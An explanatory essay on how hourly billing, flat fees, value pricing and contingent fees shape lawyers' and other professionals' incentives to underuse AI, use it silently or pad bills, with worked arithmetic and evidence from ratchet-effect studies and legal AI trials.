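# Hourly billing, fixed fees and the incentive to hide or avoid AI in professional work

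## How professional work is priced and what AI does to the hours

Lawyers, auditors, consultants and freelancers either charge by the hour for their work or set the fee some other way. Generative AI, software that drafts, summarizes and analyzes text on request, shortens much of that work. Under hourly billing, a faster job brings in less money, so a professional may avoid the software, use it without saying so, or charge for hours nobody worked. The form of the fee also affects who benefits from the time saved.

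Suppose a company asks a law firm to review a supply contract. A lawyer needs ten hours to do it without AI and four with it, including the time to check the AI's output against the contract and correct it. The lawyer's rate is $600 an hour, roughly the 2025 average for lawyers outside the hundred top-grossing US firms, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). The same review therefore comes to $6,000 without AI and $2,400 with it.

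### Ways to charge for the job

Under hourly billing, the client pays a set rate for each hour worked and so bears the risk of a long job. If a contract's schedules turn out to be disorganized and the review takes fifteen hours, the client pays for all fifteen.

A flat fee moves that risk to the firm, because the client pays an amount agreed in advance however many hours the work takes. A capped fee splits the risk, because the client pays by the hour up to a ceiling and the firm is not paid for hours beyond it.

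With a contingent fee, the client pays only if a stated result comes about. American injury lawyers commonly work this way, taking a share of what the client recovers. The firm bears both the risk that the job runs long and the risk that it earns nothing. A value price is a fee based on what the result is worth to the client, not on hours or cost. Once the parties agree on it, it works like a flat fee, and the firm again bears the risk of a long job. The two differ in how the parties set the amount, since a flat fee usually starts from an estimate of the hours.

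With some invented terms for the contract review, the client would pay:

| Fee | Terms | Job takes 4 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly billing | $600 an hour | $2,400 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Flat fee | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Capped fee | $600 an hour, at most $7,200 | $2,400 | $6,000 | $7,200 |
| Contingent fee | $10,000 if the supplier accepts the client's main changes | $10,000 or nothing | $10,000 or nothing | $10,000 or nothing |
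| Value price | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

Engagement letters also use other names for fees. *The billable hour is not dead, but AI is chipping away* (Stashenko, 2026) describes blended fees, where the client pays one rate for every lawyer's time, and subscriptions, where the client pays a set amount each month. A blended fee is still hourly billing, and a subscription is close to a flat fee that renews.

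A fee labelled flat can in practice be a capped fee. Some clients who agree to a flat fee still require the firm to record its time, a practice called shadow billing. *How the Billable Hour Can Survive Generative AI* (Perlin, 2025) quotes two consultants who say that these clients then pay the flat fee or the hourly total, whichever is lower. The firm therefore absorbs the extra hours when a job runs long, but is paid less when it finishes quickly.

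Pricing varies by profession. Companies and their auditors usually agree on a fee before the work starts, though the auditor may ask for more if the job overruns. Freelancers charge both hourly rates and fixed fees, often on the same platform.

### From recorded hours to money

Hourly billing involves more steps than multiplying hours by a rate. As Perlin sets it out, the client first agrees to rates for particular lawyers and staff. They log each task and its time, often in tenths of an hour, and the firm builds the invoice from the log. Client and firm negotiate reductions, and the client pays what remains. The firm covers salaries, rent and software out of that, and the partners share the rest. He condenses this into an equation:

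firm's compensation = hours worked × rate − reductions − expenses

The third term accounts for write-offs, which are recorded hours the firm is never paid for, either because a partner strikes them before the bill goes out or because the client refuses to pay. Firms call the share they are paid for "realization." Thomson Reuters puts it at 85.6% on average for associates, the salaried lawyers below partner level. At that rate, ten associate hours at $600 an hour bring in about $5,140, the equivalent of leaving nearly an hour and a half unpaid.

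The first hours AI removes may therefore be hours nobody was paying for. Thomson Reuters uses this argument to explain how firms can automate and still hire. But it holds only for the first hour and a half saved on an average ten-hour job, and the contract review saves six hours.

The change affects individual lawyers through the billable target, the number of client-chargeable hours a firm expects from each employee in a year. Most salaried lawyers do not earn more for each extra hour, but Perlin notes that some get a bonus for reaching a target. An associate who finishes the ten-hour review in four hours loses no salary, but she has to find six more billable hours elsewhere to stay on target. If her target were 1,900 hours, she would need 475 four-hour reviews to reach it, instead of 190 ten-hour ones.

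### What the client cannot see

A credence good is a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much work the job needed or how much the seller did. By contrast, a shopper can judge a chair before buying it and a restaurant meal after eating it. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of credence qualities in 1973.

Contract review is hard for a client to check. A client who can tell whether the job needed ten hours could probably have done much of it in-house, and only the lawyer knows whether she spent ten. The quality is just as hard to judge, because a clause she missed may surface in a dispute years later, or never.

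A study of court files gives some idea of how many errors can stay hidden. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students rechecked 188 Los Angeles debt-collection cases in which the court had already granted a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who did not respond. They found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases, inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum in 10%, and errors that called for an amended filing in 32%. The court's attorneys had about four minutes for each case, while the students took about fourteen, and three students checked each file. A client paying a bill is in a similar position to the court, because these errors came to light only when somebody did the work again.

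An itemized record of hours is a partial remedy. Perlin counts it among the benefits of hourly billing for clients, who can see which lawyer did what and question it. AI weakens this remedy somewhat, because a client who sees ten hours billed for a contract review has no reason to question the entry if such reviews used to take ten hours.

### How the hour took over

Hourly billing is fairly recent. Into the twentieth century, American lawyers charged fixed fees, contingent fees, or a round sum at the end of the year for "Professional Services Rendered," which they set by reviewing the file and using their judgment. Reginald Heber Smith introduced systematic timekeeping at the Boston Legal Aid Society in 1913 to measure how efficiently his office worked, not to bill clients. His system used six-minute units, which Stashenko says are still the most common.

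Lawyers who thought they earned too little pushed for hourly billing. Starting in the 1930s and 1940s, state bars, the bodies that regulate lawyers, issued schedules of fees for particular tasks, and many disciplined members who charged less. Lawyers were still dissatisfied with their incomes when a committee of the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organization, argued for hourly rates in a pamphlet called *The 1958 Lawyer and His 1938 Dollar*. The committee advised lawyers to calculate their rates by assuming 1,300 fee-earning hours a year, which Perlin finds quaint compared with what the largest firms expect today.

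In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* that the minimum fee schedules broke antitrust law. Two years later it allowed lawyers to advertise. With the schedules gone, firms needed another way to set prices, and by Perlin's account hourly billing dominated at firms of every size by the 1980s. Stashenko dates the change earlier, to between 1950 and 1970. Hourly billing drew complaints, including from Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who told a graduating law class in 1996 that the billable hour "rewards inefficiency."

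Hourly billing has outlasted the complaints about it, for reasons that scholars still debate. Thomson Reuters reports that 90% of legal spending is still under standard hourly arrangements. The figure comes from Legal Tracker, its billing software for corporate legal departments, so it describes companies and their outside firms better than it describes people buying a will or a divorce. Perlin cites an estimate that alternative fees cover 15% to 25% of matters. Because this is a share of matters rather than spending, both figures can be right if flat fees go mostly to smaller jobs.

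### How much time AI saves

The best recent evidence for law is a randomized trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Upper-level law students completed realistic legal assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research product that bases its answers on retrieved legal sources. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%.

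Those percentages measure productivity, not hours saved. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), an account of the working-paper version with 127 students, gives the times separately. Vincent AI cut completion time by 14% to 37% in five of six assignments, and o1-preview cut it by 12% to 28%. A 37% cut in time raises output per hour by about 59%, so the productivity figures above that must reflect something besides speed, and the graders did find better work in four of the six assignments. Only the time saved affects an hourly bill, and cuts of 12% to 37% would shorten a ten-hour job to between 6.3 and 8.8 hours.

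The participants were students with no client or malpractice insurer. Two law firms and the two law schools involved funded the research, and Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that OpenAI and the maker of Vincent AI supplied their products free.

A second trial suggests similar time savings. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for the default-judgment reviews described above and tested it with 66 law students. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and highlighted the supporting passages in the case file. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster per requirement on average and 6.0% more accurate. Time savings reached 34% where students had to search long documents.

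Easy checking probably accounts for part of that result. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut task time by 30%, while AI summaries saved no time. The saving can disappear when a lawyer has to verify everything from scratch. A senior associate quoted in Understanding AI's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession* had asked a junior colleague to double-check an AI analysis that was vital to a case, and the checking took more time than the AI had saved.

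The contract review is only an illustration, and its 60% cut, from ten hours to four, is steeper than anything in either trial. But o1-preview dates from 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. The Remote Labor Index tracks some of that improvement on paid freelance work. AI agents, systems that carry out a whole task by themselves, attempt real freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

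The index counts finished projects but does not measure how long people work on them. When the agent succeeds, the freelancer still has to brief it and check the result, which could take a small fraction of the hours the project used to take. On the other 59% of projects, the freelancer may get a useful draft or may spend hours finding out that the draft is unusable.

### Four behaviors that look alike

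People who worry about AI and professional fees often fail to distinguish between several kinds of conduct that call for different responses. The example of the contract review, billed by the hour, helps to show the differences.

Underuse means not using AI on a task where it would save time or improve the work. The lawyer works ten hours and accurately bills ten, but the client pays $6,000 for a review that could have cost $2,400. Fees are only one cause. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, ran an experiment with 164 law students taking an exam, so billing played no part. Of those who had optional access to a language model, 26% used it. About ten minutes of training raised that to 41%, and the trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained one. Access without training did not improve performance, so some of the students who ignored the model may have lost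 nothing by it. A firm that changes its fees but skips the training should expect some underuse to remain.

Padding is billing for more hours than the lawyer worked. For example, a lawyer uses AI to finish a job in four hours but bills the ten it would once have taken. Her invoice is identical to that of a lawyer who charges the same rate and works all ten hours without AI, so the client cannot tell from the invoices which lawyer lied about her hours.

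Silent use means using AI without telling the client or the manager, and the bill may still be accurate. If the lawyer works four hours, bills four and does not mention the software, the client saves $3,600 without learning why. Silent use may be widespread, since Thomson Reuters says most clients do not know whether or how their outside firms use generative AI, but this does not show that the bills are wrong. Under a flat fee, a lawyer can stay silent about AI without padding the bill because there are no billed hours to misstate.

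In open use, the lawyer tells the client that AI did part of the review and bills the four hours she worked. If she discloses the AI use but bills ten hours, she is still padding the bill.

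## Working out what each kind of fee rewards

Padding, underuse and silent use each pay under some fees and lose money under others, and a little arithmetic shows which. Take the contract review again, but give it to a lawyer in solo practice, who keeps whatever she bills and has no billable target to meet. The numbers are invented:

- The review takes h0 = 10 hours by hand and h1 = 4 hours with AI, including checking.
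- Her rate is r = $400 an hour.
- An hour that AI frees is worth v = $100 to her, whether she spends it on a smaller job, on finding clients or at home.
- The tool costs her k = $50 per review.

Using AI on this job frees six hours worth $600 and costs $50 for the tool, so it creates $550 of value. The fee doesn't change that amount, but it affects who receives it and whether she uses AI at all, because she won't if it makes her poorer.

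### Hourly billing

Under hourly billing she can work by hand, use AI and bill the four hours she worked, or use AI and bill ten.

| Choice | Formula | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, bills 10 hours | r × h0 | $4,000 |
| AI, bills 4 hours (honest use) | r × h1 + v × (h0 − h1) − k | $2,150 |
| AI, bills 10 hours (padding) | r × h0 + v × (h0 − h1) − k | $4,550, less the expected penalty |

Using AI honestly leaves her $1,850 worse off than working by hand. The client saves $2,400, which is the entire $550 gain from AI plus $1,850 that the lawyer used to earn.

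Subtracting the first formula from the second gives (v − r) × (h0 − h1) − k. This is negative whenever a freed hour is worth less to her than a billed one. She loses another $300 for every further hour a better tool removes. Jia's *Beyond the Billable Hour* gives a larger example from the law professor Nancy Rapoport and the legal-software founder Joseph Tiano, in which cutting a document review from 40 hours to 8 could reduce the firm's revenue by 80%. The problem is older than generative AI. The New Jersey State Bar Association's *Time Versus Value Billing (Shifting the Risk)* calls it the "productivity paradox" and concludes that lawyers who only bill hours have "a pecuniary incentive to underutilize technology."

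Unpaid hours slightly reduce the loss from honest AI use. At the average realization for associates, 85.6%, the ten-hour review brings in $3,424. If the client pays for all four hours of the AI-assisted review, honest use is still worth $2,150, and the gap narrows from $1,850 to $1,274. Jia cites research that the average partner also writes down over 300 hours a year.

She could instead charge more for AI-assisted hours. At $862.50 an hour, honest use earns her as much as manual work, because four hours bring in $3,450 and the freed time, minus the cost of the tool, is worth the other $550. The client would pay $550 less than for manual work. Any rate between $862.50 and $1,000 leaves both of them better off, although a client who compares hourly rates across firms will see that hers has more than doubled. The higher rate also makes padding more profitable, since each invented hour brings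 in at least $862.50 instead of $400.

### What penalties do

The expected penalty for padding is the chance of being caught multiplied by what she would then lose, including refunds, fines and future clients. If she would lose $11,000 and has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $550.

At that level, padding is worth as much as working by hand. At any higher level, she stops padding but works by hand instead of using AI honestly. If the loss is $20,000, again with a 5% probability, padding is worth $3,550, manual work $4,000 and honest use $2,150. She therefore works ten hours without AI and sends an accurate bill for $4,000. The client pays the same as under the padded bill, and the $550 of value from AI is lost.

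Raising the fine further does not help. Even certain disbarment would only stop her from padding, and manual work would still leave her $1,850 better off than honest use of AI. A lawyer who would never falsify a time record, whatever the odds of detection, faces the same choice between manual work and honest use. Penalties alone can therefore lead lawyers to underuse AI, and a regulator who saw padded bills disappear could wrongly conclude that lawyers were using it honestly.

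Penalties are still useful, partly because an accurate bill gives the client useful information even when the price does not fall. Also, a fee that makes honest use more attractive than manual work does not remove the incentive to pad, because at $400 an hour padding always brings in $2,400 more than honest use before any penalty. With a 5% chance of detection, she would have to risk losing more than $48,000 before honest use paid better on average.

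### A lawyer with work waiting

The value of a freed hour matters more than any other number here. If she has a queue of clients at her usual rate, each freed hour is worth $400 to her instead of $100. Manual work still brings in $4,000, while honest use of AI is now worth $1,600 + $2,400 − $50 = $3,950.

She falls only $50 short, which is the price of the tool. She would make up the difference if she charged $412.50 for AI-assisted hours or if the client paid for the software. Small benefits not counted in the model, such as less tedium or a quicker turnaround for an important client, could also persuade her to use the tool.

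The queue makes padding more tempting, however. She can bill this client for ten hours and sell the six freed hours to others, so she is paid for sixteen hours after working ten. Padding is worth $6,350 before penalties, and she gives it up only if the expected penalty exceeds $2,350. At a 5% chance of detection, her loss if caught would have to exceed $47,000, compared with $11,000 for the lawyer with time to spare.

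Most professionals probably fall somewhere between these cases, and the same person can move from one to the other within a year. At v = $250, honest use falls $950 short. A firm that measures AI use only in busy months will therefore overestimate how willing its lawyers are to use AI in slow months, when they need the billable hours.

### Flat fees

Now suppose the client and the lawyer agree on a fee of $4,000 before the review starts. If she does the work manually, she receives $4,000. If she uses AI, she receives the same fee, frees six hours worth $600 and pays $50 for the tool, for a total of $4,550. She gains $550 by using AI, with no penalty to subtract because she has reported no hours.

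That equals the gain from undetected padding under hourly billing. The client pays $4,000 in both cases, so a flat fee set at the old hourly total passes none of the savings on to the client. The client does, however, know the price in advance and receive an accurate invoice.

Even when a lawyer quotes a fixed price, her firm's record-keeping can give her a reason to record false hours. NJSBA describes a fictional estate-planning lawyer who quotes $2,500 for a set of documents and finishes them in three hours. Her firm accepts only hourly entries, at $150 an hour, so she records 16.6 hours to reach the price she quoted, and those hours appear on the client's bill. Recording three hours would have produced a fee of $450. A slower colleague actually spends about sixteen hours on the same documents, and the firm treats the two as equally productive.

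Shadow billing removes the gain, because the AI-assisted review then brings in only its hourly total of $1,600. That makes the review worth $2,150 to the lawyer, the same as honest use under hourly billing.

The $550 gain depends on a large time saving, but the incentives point the same way when the saving is smaller. With the smaller time savings from the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, using AI would still gain $70 to $320 under a flat fee and lose money under honest hourly billing. Under a flat fee, AI stops being profitable only when it saves less than half an hour, which is too little to cover the cost of the tool.

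### How the ratchet effect works

So far the fee has stayed at $4,000, but a client who discovers that the review took four hours instead of ten may want to pay less for the next one. The six hours saved are worth $2,400 at her hourly rate. If the client cuts each later fee by more than $550, or 23% of that amount, she would have done better to keep working by hand at $4,000.

An even split of the saving fails this test. Half of $2,400 is $1,200, which leaves her with a fee of $2,800 and a total of $3,350. The split fails because the $2,400 values the time saved at her billing rate, while the freed hours are worth only $600 to her. Gain-sharing contracts, which divide the saving by an agreed formula, have to allow for that difference. A lawyer with a queue could give up almost 98% of the $2,400, because her flat-fee gain is $2,350.

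The longer a client stays with her, the more reason she has to hide her speed. She keeps the full $550 on the first job, before the client learns how fast she is. If only one more job follows, the client can take up to 46% of the saving before she regrets using AI. With four more jobs the limit falls to 29%, and over a long relationship it approaches 23%.

Economists call it the ratchet effect when workers hide a gain in productivity because revealing it would lower their future pay or raise their targets. Sociologists observed it in factories before economists modeled it. In *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique*, the French translation of a 1952 article, Roy (2000) recounts eleven months in 1944 and 1945 as a drill operator in an American machine shop. Neither his managers nor his coworkers knew he was studying them.

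The shop paid by the piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. Operators could earn much more on well-paid jobs, but they held themselves to about $1.25. When Roy arrived, Jack Starkey, an experienced operator, told him that if he turned in $1.50 an hour, the company would pay him once, then retime the job and halve the price. Roy came to follow the rule closely. In his records, 64% of the roughly 669 hours in which he earned at least the minimum at piece rates fell between $1.25 and $1.29 an hour, and only an hour and a half went above $1.34.

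Roy estimated that the ceiling wasted 286 of the 786.5 hours, or 36%, on the twenty jobs that could have paid more than $1.30. Without it he could have averaged $2.01 an hour. He based these figures on fairly short tests of his top speed, though he thought he could have kept up most of those speeds with practice.

Ed Sokolsky, a night-shift operator, told Roy about finishing a ten-hour job in four hours and idling for the rest of the night, with no bosses around to see it. Starkey worked the same machine by day, under supervision, and had to drag the work out to fill his eight hours. The ratchet effect leads a flat-fee lawyer to respond in one of the same two ways. If the client cannot see her hours, she can use AI silently and keep the $550 on every job. If the client can see them, through shadow billing or software logs, she can look slow only by working slowly, so she goes back to working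 by hand.

Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, derive much the same division mathematically. In their model, a worker chooses which methods to reveal before the client designs the contract, and the client does not suspect that anything is missing. For example, a software developer might hide streamlined workflows while scoping a project. When the client cannot verify costs, the worker reveals the best method but claims that it costs as much as the result is worth, so the client pays that amount and the worker keeps the entire surplus. When the client can verify costs, the worker has to bear whatever cost she claims, if necessary by wasting effort. Deng and Li prove that she can still secure at least 1/e of the greatest possible surplus, or about 37%. Verification therefore helps the client less than one might expect, and it can cause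 real waste. The result assumes a naive client, and fewer companies will be naive as their own staff use AI.

### Why a client's promise may not be enough

The economic theory came from Soviet-style planning, where a ministry set each factory's targets partly by its past output. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models the factory's choice as a trade-off between higher rewards now and harder targets later.

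Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) asked what happens when a planner cannot commit to future terms in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. In their model, a firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. The planner pays a lump sum plus a bonus for each unit of output, and must make the terms good enough for an unproductive firm to keep operating. A productive firm can meet the same terms at lower cost and keeps the difference as profit. That profit grows as the planner becomes more convinced that the firm is unproductive, because the planner then offers a larger bonus. High output in the first period reveals that the firm is productive, and the planner can then set second-period terms that remove the profit. The productive firm therefore has a reason to produce less in the first period.

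The planner can persuade the firm to reveal its private information, but may have to offer first-period terms that would be too generous if there were no second period. Freixas and colleagues expected the idea to apply to any long-run relationship in which one side has private information. A law firm's client may likewise have to offer something in return for learning how long the work really takes, and should expect little candor otherwise.

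A promise not to cut the fee would solve the problem if the lawyer believed it. Roy quotes an engineer's account of Western Electric, which had a reputation for never cutting a piece price. When a job paid too well, the company had its engineers redesign it and then set new terms. A client can similarly change the scope of a review. But promises have held in some places. *When Piece Rates Work* describes cotton spinning in Lancashire, where workers and firms negotiated lists of standard piece rates that gave workers a share of the gains from new techniques. Firms did not cut the rates, and workers did not hold back effort. Community standards held mill owners to the lists, so individual workers did not have to enforce them alone.

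### How strong the evidence for ratcheting is

Roy's coworkers talked constantly about price cuts, but he pointed out that this did not prove that fear of cuts made them hold back. An earlier school of researchers had blamed the workers' failure to understand management's economic reasoning. *Back to the Shop Floor* (Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues, 2019), a review of factory studies, reports that workers in British factories held back finished work on well-paid jobs for fear of rate cuts, and put pressure on any "job-spoiler" who worked too fast. It also connects this conduct to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. If the flat-fee lawyer thinks that way about her fee, a client could deter her from using AI by taking only about 11% of the $2,400.

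Experiments offer better evidence of cause. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, paid participants at Texas Tech University by the piece for a real task over two periods. Some had a fixed rate throughout, which showed what people could produce with no reason to hold back. Others knew that high output in the first period would lower their rate in the second, and they produced significantly less. When the cut depended on a whole group's output, the effect almost vanished, because each person had an incentive to work at full speed and let others hold back. The effect returned when group members could talk beforehand.

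A client who sets fees from one lawyer's hours therefore gives her a strong reason to hide them. A client who uses averages across many firms gives her much less reason, as long as the firms do not coordinate. Participants who held back were also less productive later, probably because they had practiced less. A lawyer who avoids AI to protect her fee may likewise be slower with it when she later needs it.

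Laboratory tasks are short and the stakes are small, but Cardella and Depew also cite a field experiment at a tree-planting firm. Workers there planted less during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher piece rate afterwards. Of the three earlier laboratory studies they review, two found the effect and one found little sign of it. In the third, the people setting quotas seldom raised them for productive workers, so the workers had little to fear. None of these experiments involved professionals or AI, so they support the mechanism but don't show how many lawyers or consultants respond this way.

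### Fees that depend on the result

Under a value price of $4,000, AI is again worth $550 to the lawyer. If the price really reflects what the review is worth to the client, the next fee stays at $4,000 even after the client learns that the work took four hours. The lawyer therefore has no reason to hide her speed, unlike under a flat fee.

She may still have a reason to hide the software. If the client thinks AI-assisted work is worth less and would take d dollars off the price, she gains by staying silent whenever d is above zero. If she can't hide it, working manually is better for her than using AI openly once the discount exceeds $550, or just under 14% of the fee. Experiments have measured such a pay penalty for AI use, and whether a value price encourages openness in practice depends on the size of that penalty.

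Few value prices are this independent of the hours worked. A client who learns that a $4,000 job took four hours may decide it was never worth that much, which brings back the ratchet effect. The lawyer is safest when the client can judge the result by something other than effort, such as a contract signed on better terms.

A contingent fee ties her pay more directly to the result. If she receives $8,000 only if she succeeds, and her chance of success is 50%, the expected fee is $4,000 and AI still frees $550 of value. But each percentage point in the chance of success is worth $80. A sloppy AI draft that lowered her chance by seven points would cancel the gain, while more thorough research that raised it by a point or two would add $80 to $160.

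### Rivals who undercut

The hourly results assume that a lawyer who works ten hours can bill for all ten. That assumption may not hold if a rival uses AI and charges $1,600 for the review.

If she loses the job, her ten free hours are worth $1,000. Suppose honest AI use always keeps the client and is worth $2,150 to her, while a $4,000 bill sometimes loses the client. Manual work still pays better than honest use if she keeps more than 38% of such jobs. Padding pays better if she keeps more than 32%, before counting any penalty. Clients who cannot judge the quality of a contract review may be slow to leave a lawyer they trust, so a few cheap rivals might have little effect.

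Once the going price is $1,600, the lawyer is worse off than in the past but no longer has a reason to underuse AI. A review by hand brings in $1,600 for ten hours, while AI makes the same fee worth $2,150.

Competition also weakens the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011) reports an experiment in which productive workers often hid their ability when they dealt with a single firm. The effect nearly disappeared with competition, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers. Competition on either side of the market could also reduce the lawyer's incentive to hide her hours. If clients compete for good lawyers, she can leave a client who cuts her fee. If lawyers compete for clients, her fee falls whether or not she reveals her hours, so hiding them doesn't protect it.

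### Clients who know what AI can do

A client can change the hourly results without knowing the exact hours. Suppose the client refuses to pay for more than five hours on a standard review. Manual work then brings in at most $2,000, which is less than the $2,150 from honest use. Any limit below about 5.4 hours has this effect. She could still pad the bill from four hours to five, but she would gain at most $400 instead of $2,400.

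This is the clearest case in which the problem with penalties goes away. Fines drove the lawyer back to manual work because slow work was still profitable, but a well-informed client makes it unprofitable. The risk is that a client knows what AI can do in general but not what this contract needs. If disorganized schedules really require ten hours, the lawyer loses half her pay for doing the job properly and may skip the schedules next time.

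Theory suggests that such knowledge could change the market abruptly. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri study a firm that can offer only short-term contracts to a worker who knows his own productivity. When both sides are very patient, a firm that initially thinks high productivity is unlikely offers the same terms whether or not the worker is productive, and never learns which he is. If it thinks high productivity is likely, it drops an unproductive worker at the start. If the same holds for professional fees, clients who assume that few lawyers can work quickly would go on paying all of them the ten-hour price. Once clients assume that most can, they would stop hiring those who cannot.

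### Demand that grows as prices fall

Cheaper reviews may lead clients to order more of them. Under hourly billing, the price falls from $4,000 to $1,600. The lawyer with time to spare makes $1,150 on each AI-assisted review after subtracting the cost of the tool and $100 for each of her four hours. She made $3,000 on a manual review, calculated the same way. To come out ahead, she needs more than 2.6 reviews for every one she did before, so her clients have to spend more than about $4,170 on reviews for every $4,000 they spent before.

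That condition is hard to meet. A client who used to send a lawyer only the largest supply contracts might well send the smaller ones too, but a lower price won't make a client need a second defense to the same lawsuit. The extra work also has to go to her rather than to a rival. If she was already fully booked, growth cannot close the gap. Ten hours of AI-assisted reviews at $400 an hour still bring in $4,000, and she has to pay for the tool two and a half times.

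Under a flat fee, extra demand simply adds to the reward for using AI, because her freed hours become more valuable.

### AI that improves the work

Schwarcz and colleagues found gains in quality as well as speed, and Jia relays Rapoport and Tiano's argument that deeper analysis can justify higher rates for complex, strategic work. Better work helps the hourly lawyer only if it brings her a higher rate, more clients or fewer malpractice claims. In the example, those benefits must be worth more than $1,850 per review for honest use of AI to leave her better off than manual work. They could be worth that much when one missed clause would cost millions, but they seem unlikely to be on a routine contract. A modest improvement in quality leaves the hourly incentive unchanged, but it means that underuse harms the client more, because the client loses quality as well as money.

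A flat fee rewards the lawyer for using AI, but its main weakness is that it also rewards her for trusting AI too much, because the client cannot easily tell whether she checked the output. Suppose she spends one of the four AI-assisted hours checking the output against the contract. Skipping the check frees an hour worth $100 to her. Under a flat fee she gains that $100, but under hourly billing she loses $300, because she gives up $400 in fees. Fear of a malpractice claim or of losing the client gives her a reason to do the check. If skipping it adds a 1% chance of a mistake that would cost her $10,000, the expected loss is $100, which exactly offsets her gain under the flat fee.

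## Choosing a fee that does not punish AI use

Clients pay for most legal work by the hour, even though a lawyer who bills her hours honestly usually earns less if she uses AI. Clients have had good reasons to accept hourly billing, and anyone who wants to replace it needs to know which of those reasons still hold.

### Why clients accept hourly billing

In *Time and Money* (1999), Shepherd and Cloud, two law professors, explain hourly billing as a way to share risk. Before 1938, American litigators mostly charged fixed fees because they could predict how much work a case would take. New federal rules then gave each side broad rights to demand evidence from the other before trial, a process known as discovery. Nobody could tell in advance whether a case would lead to a long fight over documents. In a 1951 survey, one lawyer said he hesitated to accept retainers, fixed payments for a period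 of work, because he could not forecast how much time discovery would take.

A lawyer who takes a case of uncertain cost for a fixed fee wants extra pay for the risk, which economists call a risk premium. Shepherd and Cloud describe a case with a 99% chance of costing $1,000 and a 1% chance of costing $100,000. A corporation with hundreds of similar cases can count on the costs averaging out, but one expensive case could wipe out the income of a two-lawyer firm. It can therefore be cheaper for the corporation to carry the risk itself and pay by the hour, even if the lawyer works longer than she needs to. In their model, client and lawyer choose the type of fee that minimizes the sum of the risk premium and the waste that the fee encourages.

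AI changes both costs. The waste from hourly billing now includes underuse of AI, which loses $550 of value on each contract review in the running example. Hourly billing is still cheaper only if the solo lawyer would want more than $550, about 14% of her $4,000 fee, to take on the risk of a flat fee.

AI may also reduce the risk of an overrun under a flat fee. Suppose disorganized schedules stretch a manual review from ten hours to fifteen. The overrun costs her five hours, worth $500. If AI shortened both the ordinary and the difficult review by 60%, they would take four and six hours, and the overrun would cost her $200. But AI adds another risk, since she may find out late that a draft is unusable. Even without AI, Shepherd and Cloud thought fixed fees might return, because large firms can now spread risk across many cases and clients trust lawyers' time records less than they once did.

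Choi's *In Defense of the Billable Hour*, published in the South Carolina Law Review, offers a different explanation, arguing that companies use hours to monitor their lawyers. An in-house lawyer who used to work at a firm knows roughly how long a routine matter takes. She can set a ceiling, dispute an entry, compare two firms and stop hiring the slower one. She can see overwork on the bill and challenge it, but she may never discover skimped work.

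Choi points to prominent small firms that do not bill their large corporate clients by the hour, although risk-sharing would favor hourly billing because the client can bear the risk more easily. Wachtell, with 272 lawyers when Choi wrote, typically took a percentage of the value of the merger it worked on. Bartlit Beck, with 83, refused to bill by the hour while representing companies such as Amazon. Individuals also often pay a flat fee for a will. A company facing its first hostile takeover and a grandfather planning his estate both lack the experience to interpret an hourly bill.

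This pattern is good evidence that monitoring matters, but it comes from only a few firms, and one as sought-after as Wachtell may be able to insist on whatever fee it likes. Choi's historical evidence is weaker because he links hourly billing to the growth of in-house legal departments in the 1970s, while Shepherd and Cloud date much of the change to the 1960s.

AI damages monitoring more than risk-sharing, at least for now. The in-house lawyer learned how long a contract review should take from manual reviews. That experience no longer helps her spot padding or judge whether a four-hour review with AI was careful. Alarie (2026), in *The billable hour is a trust contract. AI just broke the terms*, calls the hour a stand-in for something harder to measure. 李 (2026), in *方法论没有死，价格死了* ("The Method Isn't Dead, the Price Is"), makes the same case about consulting, arguing that firms charged for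 time because nobody could put a price on insight. This worked as long as two weeks of analysis usually produced more than two days did.

Hours still measure how long a qualified person gave the work their attention, which matters more when software writes the draft. A billing entry for an hour spent checking the draft against the contract is therefore useful. Clients can also relearn how much time is normal by running similar contracts through their own AI tools. Monitoring by clients then encourages lawyers to use AI instead of working manually.

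### What clients chose when lawyers could bid any fee

Auctions in the Netherlands show what clients prefer when they can compare fees side by side. Between November 2004 and December 2008, XS2Justice, a Dutch network of legal advisers, auctioned clients' cases among about 50 small and medium-sized law firms. The clients were individuals and smaller businesses with ordinary civil disputes, such as dismissals, family matters and unpaid debts. Lawyers could bid an hourly rate, a fixed fee, or a mixed fee that was fixed for a set number of hours and hourly after that. The client saw the bids, each lawyer's years of experience and the town where she worked, but not her name.

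Economists analyzed 283 bids in 86 auctions, 30 of which ended without a winner. Hourly bids were the most common in almost every combination of fee types offered, but they never won the most auctions. When clients received only fixed and hourly bids and chose a winner, they always chose a fixed bid. After adjusting for price, experience and distance, fixed bids were significantly more likely to win than hourly bids. Mixed bids had no clear advantage over hourly bids in the main analysis.

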